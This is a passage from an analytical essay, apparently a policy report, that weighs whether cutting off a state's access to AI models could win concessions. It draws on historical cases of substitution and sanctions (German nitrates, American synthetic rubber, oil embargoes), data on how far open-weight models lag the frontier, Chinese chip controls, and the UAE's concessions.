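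The American synthetic rubber programme could have started earlier. In February 1941 Jones cancelled a plan for synthetic plants, and officials under him said the rubber stock would last three years. Even the larger stock of April 1942 was only ten months' supply at the 1941 rate of use. The 51 plants eventually cost about $700 million to build and $2 million a day to run, which Field thinks was far more than a bigger stockpile would have cost.

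### German nitrates in the First World War

Germany had faced a similar race in August 1914. It needed nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. About half the nitrogen came from Chile, which supplied some 750,000 tons of nitrate a year until the British navy stopped the shipments. The army had prepared for a short war, and that autumn chemists and industrialists warned that the explosives factories would run out of nitrate in 1915. The army gained some time by seizing stocks in the port of Antwerp.

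German industry already had two ways of taking nitrogen from the air. In the cyanamide process, a furnace heats calcium carbide, made from lime and coal, to about 1,000°C in nitrogen gas. Farmers can spread the product on fields, or a factory can treat it with steam to get ammonia. In the Haber-Bosch process, nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia over an iron catalyst at about 500°C and 200 times atmospheric pressure. Fritz Haber demonstrated it in the laboratory in 1909, and the chemical company BASF, where Carl Bosch led the work, opened the first plant at Oppau in September 1913. BASF designed the plant to make 30 tons of ammonia a day, which contained less than a tenth of the nitrogen that came from Chile.

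Explosives require nitric acid, so BASF also had to convert ammonia into acid on a scale nobody had tried. Bosch promised the government in the autumn of 1914 that he could do it, and Oppau was delivering by May 1915. The state paid for large new cyanamide works at Piesteritz and Chorzów, which started up around the end of that year. In 1916 BASF began building a second ammonia plant with government money at Leuna, beyond the reach of French aircraft, and shipped the first ammonia from it in April 1917. By 1918 the two Haber-Bosch plants were producing roughly 100,000 tons of nitrogen a year, nearly as much as Chile had supplied.

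The army therefore kept firing, but it got nitrogen before farms did. In the later war years German fields received only about half as much as in 1913, a loss of perhaps 100,000 tons a year. A kilogram of nitrogen typically adds 10 to 20 kilograms of grain, so the shortage would have reduced the harvest, which was about 30 million tons before the war, by 1 to 2 million tons a year. This was a small part of the 40 percent fall in farm output, which owed more to the loss of men and horses. Even so, it shows that a country can nominally replace a good while its civilians still go short of it.

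### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Both these cases are single countries at war, and nobody can say how they would have fared with a different stock or chemical industry. Napoleon's blockade of Britain is a better test because it affected some French regions much more than others. In 1806 he banned British goods from the Continent to ruin British trade, which also cut France off from the world's leading maker of machine-spun cotton yarn. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Réka Juhász (2018) studied whether French regions that lost access to British yarn began to spin more of their own by machine.

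Smugglers kept bringing some British yarn into France. Before the wars most of it had crossed the Channel or the North Sea, but once France had closed that coast, smugglers used longer routes, many of them through the Mediterranean. The journey to northern France became far longer, while the journey to the south changed much less. Juhász calculated the shortest available route from London to each French department before and during the blockade, and used the increase to measure how much protection the department's spinners had gained. The war determined these routes, so the increase had little to do with how promising a department's cotton industry already was.

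She then found that spindles per head grew more between 1803 and 1812 in departments where the route from London had lengthened more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection predicts an increase about as large as the average department's total spindles per head at the end of the blockade. The better protected departments still did more machine spinning decades later, and had higher industrial output per head until the second half of the nineteenth century.

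The study compares departments with each other, so it doesn't measure how much France as a whole gained, and French buyers paid more for yarn in the meantime. French spinners also had a head start because some were already using the machines, although British law forbade exporting them. They could still get raw cotton, though at a higher price.

### What the successes had in common

In each case somebody had already made the substitute work, at least on a small scale. American chemists started from a German rubber called Buna S, and the Soviet Union had made synthetic rubber in quantity for years. The Baruch committee criticised American officials for never having asked the Soviet Union for help. Each country also had access to the raw materials, capital to build plants and time before the shortage became unbearable.

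| Case | Process already in use | Main inputs | Who paid | Time to large-scale output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton yarn, from 1806 | Spinning machines, in France and Britain | Raw cotton, at a higher price | Mill owners, whom the blockade protected | About six years |
| German nitrogen, from 1914 | Haber-Bosch and cyanamide | Air, coal and lime | The state and BASF | About three years |
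| American rubber, from 1942 | Buna S | Oil and grain alcohol | The federal government | About two years |
| German liquid fuel, from 1936 | Hydrogenation of coal | Coal | The state and industry | Seven to eight years |

German synthetic fuel met all these conditions but was only a partial success. By 1927 the Leuna plant was making petrol by hydrogenation, which treats coal with hydrogen under high pressure, and Hitler's Four Year Plan added many more plants from 1936. By early 1944 synthetic plants were making about 124,000 barrels of fuel a day, roughly half of Germany's supply and more than 90 percent of its aviation petrol. The fuel cost several times as much as imported petrol, and each ton took several tons of coal to make.

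The plants were also large and impossible to hide. American bombers began attacking them in May 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey later found that output had fallen from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September. Japan adopted a similar plan in 1937 but lacked the steel, equipment and experience to carry it out. It made only a small fraction of the planned fuel, which left it exposed when its foreign oil stopped in 1941.

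### What a state still has after an AI cut-off

A ministry that uses a hosted model has no stock to draw on if access is cut off, so its loss depends on how quickly it can switch to another model. If it has a second supplier under contract and software that works with both, switching may take only hours or days. Setting up an open-weight model on its own chips will take longer, and buying the chips first could take months.

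A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using them during a cut-off, because use doesn't consume them and the developer can't take them back. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The model works as well at the end of a cut-off as at the start, but it falls behind models elsewhere. If nobody supplies newer weights, each year of the cut-off adds a year to its lag.

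This matters very little for translating letters but a great deal for competitive work, such as defending a network against attackers who have newer models or selling software abroad. The formula for grain or rubber uses a fixed monthly need, but in competitive work the need rises as others improve.

Chips lie between the two, because they keep working after a ban but eventually wear out. Large cloud companies write off their servers over about five to six years. If a country's chips last five years and it bought equal numbers in each of the past five, it would still have the newest 60 percent after two years without deliveries. But it would have fallen behind countries that kept buying, and the newest models might not run well on its older chips.

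### How far open-weight models lag

The best substitute for a hosted model is usually the best open-weight one, so its lag behind the frontier roughly measures what a denied state loses. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the same index of tests, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

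| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out 29 days earlier, and the lag had grown by a day each day since. The lag would grow at the same rate for a state that had the weights but could get nothing newer. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

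Ergo scores at the level Fable 5 reached on its release in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher. By Raschka's dates, a state that lost Fable 5 on 12 June and had enough chips could therefore have been running an open-weight model with a better score by 4 November, less than five months later. By then, however, the best closed models were well above Fable 5.

Epoch AI gets a similar result with its index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both measures leave out models that developers keep for themselves, so open-weight models are further behind the best models in existence.

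Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, where a lag could be most dangerous. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October with a score of 160. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the lag was six to seven months. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

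Kimi K3 finished far behind the leading closed models in the British and American test in July, but the test also shows how fast open-weight models were improving. It used software flaws from V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs from websites (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent at building attacks that exploit these flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier.

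Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average in the institutes' simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3's score for building attacks came from a single benchmark. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

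The lag in hacking has probably been shrinking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a British estimate of 4 to 7 months for recent open-weight models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight models can now do serious security work. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws by examining patches that had not yet reached users. A defender who had lost access to closed models could use the same ability to decide which patches to install first.

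### The cost of making a frontier model

A state that doesn't want to depend on other people's published weights would have to train its own model. Developers rarely publish their costs, but Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate that the chips and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in leading-edge costs at two to three and a half times a year. If that growth has continued since GPT-4's release in 2023, a frontier run in 2026 costs between $320 million and $1.7 billion.

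Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was about $490 million. That is at the top of the range the same calculation gives for 2025, so the higher figure for 2026 may be more accurate.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues found that pay for research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the models they examined. Laboratories also spend heavily on experiments and on models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of that went to the final runs of its released models. India's proposed fund of about $5 billion a year could therefore pay for a frontier training run but would struggle to support a frontier laboratory. By comparison, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding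 round in May 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

They conclude that training at the leaders' pace is out of reach for nearly every state, but running models on national machines is not. The historical conditions support this. Published papers and open-weight models have made much of the process known, and a rich country can find capital and electricity. Chips are the missing input, because a state that has just lost access to American models may also be unable to buy American chips. Germany, by contrast, could make nitrates after 1914 because it had the air, coal and lime on its own territory.

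### China under chip controls

China meets more of these conditions than any other denied state, and it has had four years since the first American chip controls. It has found a substitute for American models but not yet for American chips.

The models are close to the frontier. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three other leading American models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. No earlier model whose developer had promised to publish the weights had come so close to the top.

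Yet that release followed a lull of more than two months after Kimi K3, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on a Chinese news site. During the lull, Chinese firms released only lighter, cheaper versions of their models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of leading models. Some commentators blamed new American defences against distillation. The columnist replies that K3.1 Pro improved despite those defences, and Moonshot has credited K3's gains to its own design changes. One release can't show how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, but it does show that they can keep advancing when distillation becomes harder.

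The record on chips is much weaker. In 2025 The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cited DeepSeek's success and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain as signs that controls could hardly slow China. About a year and a half later, the essay looks right about models but premature about chips, since Huawei's output of AI compute is still a tiny fraction of Nvidia's. By comparison, American synthetic rubber and German ammonia had each largely replaced the lost imports within three years.

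Chips are harder to replace than rubber was, for two reasons. Rubber did the same job in 1944 as in 1941, but Nvidia's chips improve every year, so Huawei has to improve faster than Nvidia to catch up. And no Chinese firm has yet shown that it can replace the Dutch extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in mass production. Knowledge of how to train a model spreads more easily, in papers, published weights and people's heads, as knowledge of spinning machines did in Napoleon's time.

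Chinese laboratories have trained their models on chips they bought legally before each rule tightened, chips they rented in foreign data centres, and chips from Huawei. They have also used smuggled chips, which may account for a third of China's compute. The controls therefore never cut China off completely, much as food kept reaching Germany through its neutral neighbours early in the First World War. Since China never had to rely on its own chips alone, its success with models doesn't show that those chips would have been enough.

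According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total compute either, because satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used.

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if American firms had kept selling freely, so the effect of the controls on them is uncertain. A shortage of compute would probably affect a laboratory's best model less than the number of large models it can train and customers it can serve, because the laboratory can concentrate its chips on one model. The lull of August to October is consistent with that, though it was short and may have had other causes. On this evidence, the controls have set China back months in the quality of its public models, and probably further in the amount of AI it can run.

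Most dependent states have neither China's engineers nor its large home market for AI, and would rely on weights that others choose to publish. In July, ChinaTalk's contributors discussed what Beijing would do with a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Three of them put the chance of an open release with little interference at 20, 35 and 45 percent, and a fourth thought the state would most likely keep the model secret. Moonshot did publish the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, as promised. If later models stay closed, a state that has already installed published models will keep them, but it will fall further behind until somebody publishes a better one.

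## Whether a cut-off wins concessions

A shortage can do great harm until a country finds a substitute, yet not change what its government does. Germans were going hungry by the winter of 1916, but Germany fought on for almost two more years. Whether Britain's blockade counts as a success depends on what Britain wanted from it.

### Weakening a state and changing its policy

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, distinguishes economic sanctions from economic warfare. Governments impose sanctions to change another government's political decision, and sanctions work, if at all, by lowering the target's income until the dispute no longer seems worth the loss. Governments wage economic warfare to reduce what an enemy can produce for its armed forces, and they need not demand anything. A strategic embargo, which withholds only goods of military importance, is a form of economic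 warfare.

Britain blockaded Germany in the First World War both to help defeat it and to coerce it. Pape judges that the blockade helped to defeat Germany but failed to coerce it, because hungry civilians put no effective pressure on their government, which gave in only when its military position was hopeless.

The American chip controls of October 2022 were a strategic embargo, because they had a military aim and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not offer to lift them in exchange for anything. A supplier that withholds AI to make a dependent state vote differently, sign a treaty or drop a Chinese contractor is imposing a sanction, which works only if the state would rather concede than go without.

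### The bargaining condition

A government that faces both a cut-off and a demand compares two losses. It yields if

D > C + R

where D is the harm it expects from going without the good, after using its stocks and substitutes, C is the cost of doing what the sender asks, and R is the cost of looking easy to coerce again. If the sender has only made a threat, the government multiplies D by p, the chance that the sender will carry it out.

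Suppose a cut-off would do a country 4 points of harm a month and the country expects it to last six months, so the total harm, D, is 24. Doing what the sender asks would do 15 points of harm. If the two states are friendly, the country might see a one-in-five chance of another demand of the same size, which makes the expected harm from future demands, R, 3. It yields, because 24 is more than 15 plus 3. A rival that expects two more such demands puts R at 30, which brings the harm from yielding to 45, so it refuses even though the shortage hurts it just as much.

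The friendly country would also refuse if it thought the threat was probably a bluff. If p, the chance that the sender carries out the threat, is one half, the country's expected loss is only 12. Once the sender stops deliveries, p rises to 1 and the country soon gives way.

In Drezner's (1998) formal model, presented in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, a government that expects frequent conflict with another state is more willing to threaten it, but the other state also expects that conflict and is less willing to concede. Allies concede more readily, according to *Serious About Sanctions* in The National Interest, because they worry less that doing so will hurt them later. The article's examples include US pressure on allies in the 1970s not to acquire nuclear weapons.

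Many states that depend on American AI are American allies or partners. If the model is right, they would give way to this kind of pressure more readily than China would, though Washington has less reason to apply it to them.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

If both governments can foresee how a dispute will end, a target that would eventually concede does better to concede before the supply stops. Drezner (2003) concluded in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that lists of imposed sanctions therefore contain most of the failures and miss many of the successes. Governments carry out threats mainly when they have misjudged each other's determination, when they can't split what is in dispute, or when neither trusts the other to keep a bargain. Lacy and Niou reached the same conclusion with their own model, in which senders mostly impose sanctions that are unlikely to work.

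Drezner tested the idea on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed trade measures over other countries' trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American procedures require officials to announce their threats in these areas, so there is a record even of threats that were never carried out. A case counted as a success only if the target changed its behaviour or enforced a new law.

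| Subject of the dispute | Cases that ended with a threat | Success rate | Cases with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56 percent | 15 | 33 percent |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58 percent | 7 | 0 percent |
| Environmental rules | 38 | 92 percent | 38 | 53 percent |
| All | 135 | 67 percent | 60 | 42 percent |

The difference for trade barriers alone narrowly fails even a loose test of statistical significance, but the difference for all 195 cases is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the United States imposed environmental sanctions, many of the targets that gave way did so within days, once they saw that the United States was not bluffing.

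These disputes were about things like fishing nets, and states may be more stubborn about territory or weapons. Drezner replies that a demand to rewrite domestic law is also politically serious. He adds cases from security policy, such as Yugoslavia's arrest of its former president Slobodan Milošević in 2001 after the United States threatened to withdraw aid. He concedes that governments may not make threats they expect to fail, which would make the threats they do make look more effective.

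Threats to cut off AI access would be hard for outsiders to see. A supplier state could privately tell a ministry that next year's access depends on a vote at the United Nations, and if the ministry complied, neither side would want to publicise the threat. The lack of a public case so far is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### The dispute over the success rate

Most of the debate starts from a count of successful economic sanctions by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the side imposing them got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, 40 qualified, or about 35 percent.

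Pape reviewed the 40 cases and accepted five as successes. Of the other 35, he thought force or the threat of force settled 18, the target conceded nothing in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. Some of his objections are hard to answer. Greece, for example, was on the list because it gave way to the League of Nations in 1925, but the League's council had rejected economic sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration instead.

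Others doubt Pape's recount of sanctions successes. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, whereas The National Interest, like many historians, credits American financial pressure. His rules also leave out cases in which sanctions and force worked together. Elliott objected to the recount in 1998, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The 2007 edition of her team's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues) covers 174 cases and still puts the success rate at about a third.

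Two larger collections of sanctions cases have since appeared. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) includes threats that were never carried out. The Global Sanctions Data Base excludes threats, and its success ratings are based mainly on official statements.

| Count | Cases | Threats without sanctions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, 1914–1990 | 115 | Only a few | 34 percent |
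| Pape's recount of the same cases | 115 | Only a few | 4 percent |
| Morgan and colleagues, 1945–2005 | 1,412 | 567 | 27 to 56 percent |
| Global Sanctions Data Base, as of 2022 | More than 1,100 | None | 35 percent of goals fully achieved, about half at least partly |

The Global Sanctions Data Base figures come from its researchers, as Koeze (2022) reported in *Boycotts, Not Bombs*. These success rates might suit the sender's officials, because a government that lifts sanctions has a motive to announce that they worked.

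The low figure in Morgan and colleagues' data counts only targets that gave in wholly or partly, and treats every unresolved case as a failure. The high figure also counts negotiated settlements as successes and leaves out unresolved cases. Counting settlements, 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanctions began. If unresolved cases count as failures, the success rate was 46 percent for cases that ended with a threat and 37 percent for cases where sanctions were imposed, a much smaller gap than in Drezner's sample.

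Sanctions by several senders succeeded in 51 percent of cases on the strict definition, compared with 31 percent for a single sender. If China did not join an American cut-off of AI, the cut-off would be multilateral only if a few allies with smaller AI industries took part.

One reason for the failures is that targets shift their trade to other countries. Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, found that sanctions cut Iran's trade with the sanctioning countries by about 55 percent. But they estimate that lifting every sanction would raise Iran's real income per head by only 4.2 percent, because so much of its trade had moved elsewhere, especially to China. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that the 2022 and 2023 sanctions cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent,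 relative to its trade with countries that imposed none. Over the same period it became much easier for Russia to trade with India, China and Turkey, which may have offset the loss.

### Six cut-offs compared

Averages over hundreds of cases mix travel bans on generals with oil embargoes. Six cut-offs of essential goods give a closer comparison with AI.

| Cut-off | Main demand | Other sources of supply | Cost to the sender | Result |
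|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied rationing of neutrals, 1914–18 | Stop passing imports to Germany | Almost none overseas | Low | Mostly conceded |
| US oil to Japan, 1941 | Leave China and Indochina | Only by conquest | Low in trade, then a war | A small offer, then war |
| Allied oil to Spain, 1944 | End tungsten sales to Germany | Almost none | Low | Mostly conceded |
| Arab oil to the US and the Netherlands, 1973–74 | Change policy towards Israel | Oil from other producers | Negative, as prices rose | Little from the main targets |
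| US grain to the Soviet Union, 1980–81 | Leave Afghanistan | Argentina, Canada, Australia, Europe | High for farmers | Nothing |
| Chinese rare earths, 2025 | Undo recent US trade measures | Few, and years away | Low | Partly conceded |

During the First World War, Britain wanted to stop overseas goods from reaching Germany through Dutch ports. The Dutch government could not promise this without endangering its neutrality, so private businessmen made the promise instead. According to 1914-1918-online, a committee of them founded the Netherlands Oversea Trust on 24 November 1914. The company received contraband from overseas on behalf of Dutch importers, who each signed a contract not to re-export it to Germany or its allies and paid a large deposit.

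According to a government answer to Parliament in Hansard (1916), goods also had to travel with an approved shipping line, and the importer had to be a real trader, not a forwarding agent or an agent of a government at war. From June 1915, an order reprinted in *Der Wirtschaftskrieg*, a German collection of wartime economic measures, allowed exports from Britain to the Netherlands only if the Trust received them or the exporter had a licence.

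Britain then moved to rationing, limiting a neutral country's imports of each good to what its own people needed. According to a British statement reprinted in *Nelson's history of the war*, this required a body like the Trust because German agents might otherwise buy the whole ration first, and Britain would then have to turn away goods meant for genuine Dutch buyers.

The Dutch gave way because they lost little by doing so. They gave up a profitable transit trade but kept their neutrality, their overseas food and much of their trade in home-grown produce with Germany. Complying had a real drawback, however, because it did not end the demands. In 1918 the United States took over Dutch merchant ships in its ports. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Taking Over of Dutch Ships*, the United States then made special grain shipments conditional on a formal Dutch protest against Germany's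 prize laws, which governed the capture of ships.

On 26 July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from America. Roosevelt had not ordered a complete oil embargo, but officials never released money for Japan to buy oil, so deliveries stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut Japan off.

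Japan held about 50 million barrels of oil. At the end of July the head of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the stock would last two years, or eighteen months if Japan went to war. Every month of talks used up oil the fleet would need, while American shipyards were building a much larger navy. On 6 September Japan's leaders resolved to complete their preparations for war by late October if diplomacy was failing. They planned to replace the lost supply by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

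The American oil embargo led Japan to offer, on 20 November 1941, to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil. The United States answered on 26 November with proposals that included a Japanese withdrawal from China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor eleven days later. A smaller demand might have delayed the war by a few months, but Japan had wanted an empire in South-East Asia before the embargo and might have fought for it later.

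Germany used Spanish tungsten to harden armour-piercing shells and machine tools. At the end of January 1944, the United States and Britain suspended oil shipments to Spain, which had almost no other source. The United States wanted a complete end to the tungsten trade, but Britain preferred to settle for less. In May, Spain agreed to limit its exports to Germany to 20 tons a month at first and 40 tons later, a fraction of the earlier trade, and the oil shipments resumed.

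Spain depended on imported oil at least as heavily as Japan did. But General Franco had to give up only a profitable trade with a country that was losing the war, whereas Japan's leaders would have had to abandon four years of conquest.

**The Arab oil embargo of 1973.** In October 1973 Arab producers began to cut output every month and stopped all shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. The oil price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January, so the producers earned more even though they sold less. International oil companies owned many of the tankers and refineries, and they sent non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere. This spread the shortage fairly evenly among importers.

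Pape counts the 1973 oil embargo as a failure because neither target changed its policy towards Israel, while Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott count it as a success. They have a point if other importers are included, because in November the European Community and Japan both called on Israel to withdraw from occupied land, and the producers spared most of Europe the next cut. The embargo also gave Washington a reason to hurry its mediation between Israel and its neighbours. But when the producers lifted it for the United States in March 1974, Israel still held most of the land, and they had won mainly statements from countries that gave up little by making them.

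**The grain embargo of 1980.** After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the sale of 17 million tons of grain but still allowed the 8 million tons that an earlier treaty guaranteed. Argentina refused to join the embargo and sold its grain to Moscow at high prices. Soviet imports still reached about 30 million tons in the year to June 1980. American farmers were furious, and President Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan, where they stayed until 1989.

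**China's rare earths in 2025.** On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago car plant for a week. The two governments reached a truce in June. The United States then lifted its new limits on selling chip-design software to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip were also part of the magnet deal.

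In October China announced much wider controls. Three weeks later it suspended them for a year, while Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them. China's 2010 cut-off of Japan had led buyers to look for other mines, but few of these were ready by 2025. China had asked Washington only to reverse measures that were a few weeks or months old.

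The small demands of 1914, 1944 and 2025 succeeded, while the large ones of 1941 and 1980 failed. Good alternatives also helped the targets of 1973 and 1980. Six selected cases cannot prove that small demands work better, and larger datasets support the pattern only weakly. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found success in 33 percent of cases with modest aims and 25 percent of those with major ones. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that among sanctions with aims unrelated to security, those seeking a specific policy change fail most often. Both datasets miss most of the easy successes, because targets are most likely to meet small demands while sanctions are still only a threat.

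### Mulder's thesis

A cut-off may also provoke a response worse than refusal. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), Nicholas Mulder argues that the threat of blockade helped destabilise the 1930s. The victors of 1918 had written economic pressure into the League of Nations' covenant as a standing punishment for aggressors. Governments that remembered wartime hunger took the threat seriously. The League acted on it in 1935, when more than fifty states restricted trade with Italy after it invaded Ethiopia.

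The League did not cut off Italy's oil, and Italy completed its conquest of Ethiopia in May 1936. But the sanctions convinced Italian and German leaders that a country without raw materials was at the mercy of those who had them. They built up stocks and substitutes, and when these fell short they looked for territory with oil, ore and grain. On this account, sanctions intended as an alternative to war gave ambitious states a reason to fight sooner.

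The strongest objection is that the ambition for conquest came before the fear of blockade. Hitler had written about taking land in the east in the 1920s, Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and Mussolini was planning to attack Ethiopia before anyone imposed sanctions on him. Governments that expected to start a war had good reason to fear a blockade. Sweden and Switzerland had also suffered from the Allied controls of the First World War, but neither tried to conquer its suppliers. The Depression also pushed countries towards self-sufficiency, because they could not earn the foreign currency to pay for imports.

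Another criticism is that the League's sanctions were too weak. Mussolini reportedly said in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw from Ethiopia within a week. If so, harsher sanctions might have taught Germany the opposite lesson. *International Economic Sanctions*, a survey chapter, uses the Ethiopian case to show how hard it is to apply enough pressure to change behaviour without escalation.

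These objections leave room for a narrower version of the thesis, that fear of a cut-off affects when and where an aggressive state attacks. Japan's falling oil stock in 1941 is good evidence for this version. In AI, the argument about self-sufficiency applies more readily than the argument about conquest, since no state can capture a frontier laboratory's abilities by occupying land. Taiwan's chip factories are a possible exception, but China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, and an invader would struggle to run the factories without foreign machines, parts and engineers.

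### How a supplier could use access to AI

Just Security defines AI coercion as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. A supplier state can withhold access partly or fully, and most of the methods resemble ones governments have already tried with goods.

**A total cut-off** is closest to the oil embargo on Japan. It does the most harm, but the supplier has nothing left to threaten and loses all its sales to the target. A rival can also step in. Gupta (2026) notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that OpenAI filled the gap within hours when the Pentagon ended its dealings with Anthropic in early 2026. Washington could prevent this abroad by applying the cut-off to every American developer, but it could not stop a Chinese developer from stepping in.

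James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects the June 2026 order to send European and Asian customers to Chinese open-weight models, which would make those customers harder for Washington to threaten next time.

**A quota** limits the amount of access. The Allies set quotas for neutrals in the First World War, and the Diffusion Rule would have set them for chips. For hosted models, a government could cap the number of requests from a country. Chatham House includes such limits in the layered controls it proposes for adversaries. By Olson's reasoning, a small cut would do little harm. Users could also get round the cap through resellers in other countries. The Allies handled the same problem by making the Oversea Trust answerable for every importer, and a cloud company that had to check each customer's identity would have much the same role.

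A supplier can also sort countries into tiers and give some better terms than others. Arab producers graded importers by their attitude to Israel in 1973, and the Diffusion Rule sorted countries by how much Washington trusted them. Tiers give every country below the top a reason to please the supplier, so the supplier doesn't have to threaten each one separately. Oil companies undermined the Arab ranking by redirecting tankers, and multinational firms could get around AI tiers by running a subsidiary's AI work through an office in a favoured country. To prevent this, the supplier would have to apply its rules by ownership as well as by location, as Anthropic and BIS have begun to do for Chinese firms.

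Delayed or weaker versions of AI models have a direct precedent in the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China. According to Gupta, France also sold India Rafale fighter jets but withheld the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to fit its own weapons. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier could slow a model's responses, quietly make it less accurate, or offer an older version, and deny doing it on purpose.

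Secret sabotage can weaken a customer, but it can't win a concession, because the customer has to know what it must do to make the sabotage stop. The customer can also check for sabotage by giving the model the same test questions every week. Openly delaying access is more useful as pressure, but open-weight models limit how long the delay can be. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind, a customer with enough chips has little reason to wait longer than that for the hosted one. For cyber security work, where open-weight models lag further, the supplier could make the customer wait longer.

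**Conditions on renewal** let the supplier repeat a demand whenever a licence or contract runs out. Spain's oil came in monthly allocations that the Allies could suspend, and Dutch grain in 1918 came shipment by shipment. The supplier loses no sales unless the customer refuses the demand. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* proposes that an existing foreign-aid relationship also strengthens a threat of sanctions, and cites earlier findings that threats of severe harm are far more effective than threats of mild harm.

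Private firms complicate every method because they own the models and sign the contracts. They lose revenue when their government restricts sales, and may lobby against the restrictions, as American farmers did in 1980. But they can also comply without a formal order. Gupta reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, agreed in 2026 to withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. A government that relies on such requests does not have to publish a rule or defend it in court.

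### The terms the Emirates accepted

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example of access in return for concessions. It wants to become a centre for AI and has the money and electricity for large data centres, but it cannot make the chips. In 2023, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips there.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to Chinese technology firms, made the first concessions. American officials worried that it might pass technology to China. By early 2024 G42 was removing Chinese equipment from its systems and had sold its investments in Chinese companies. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

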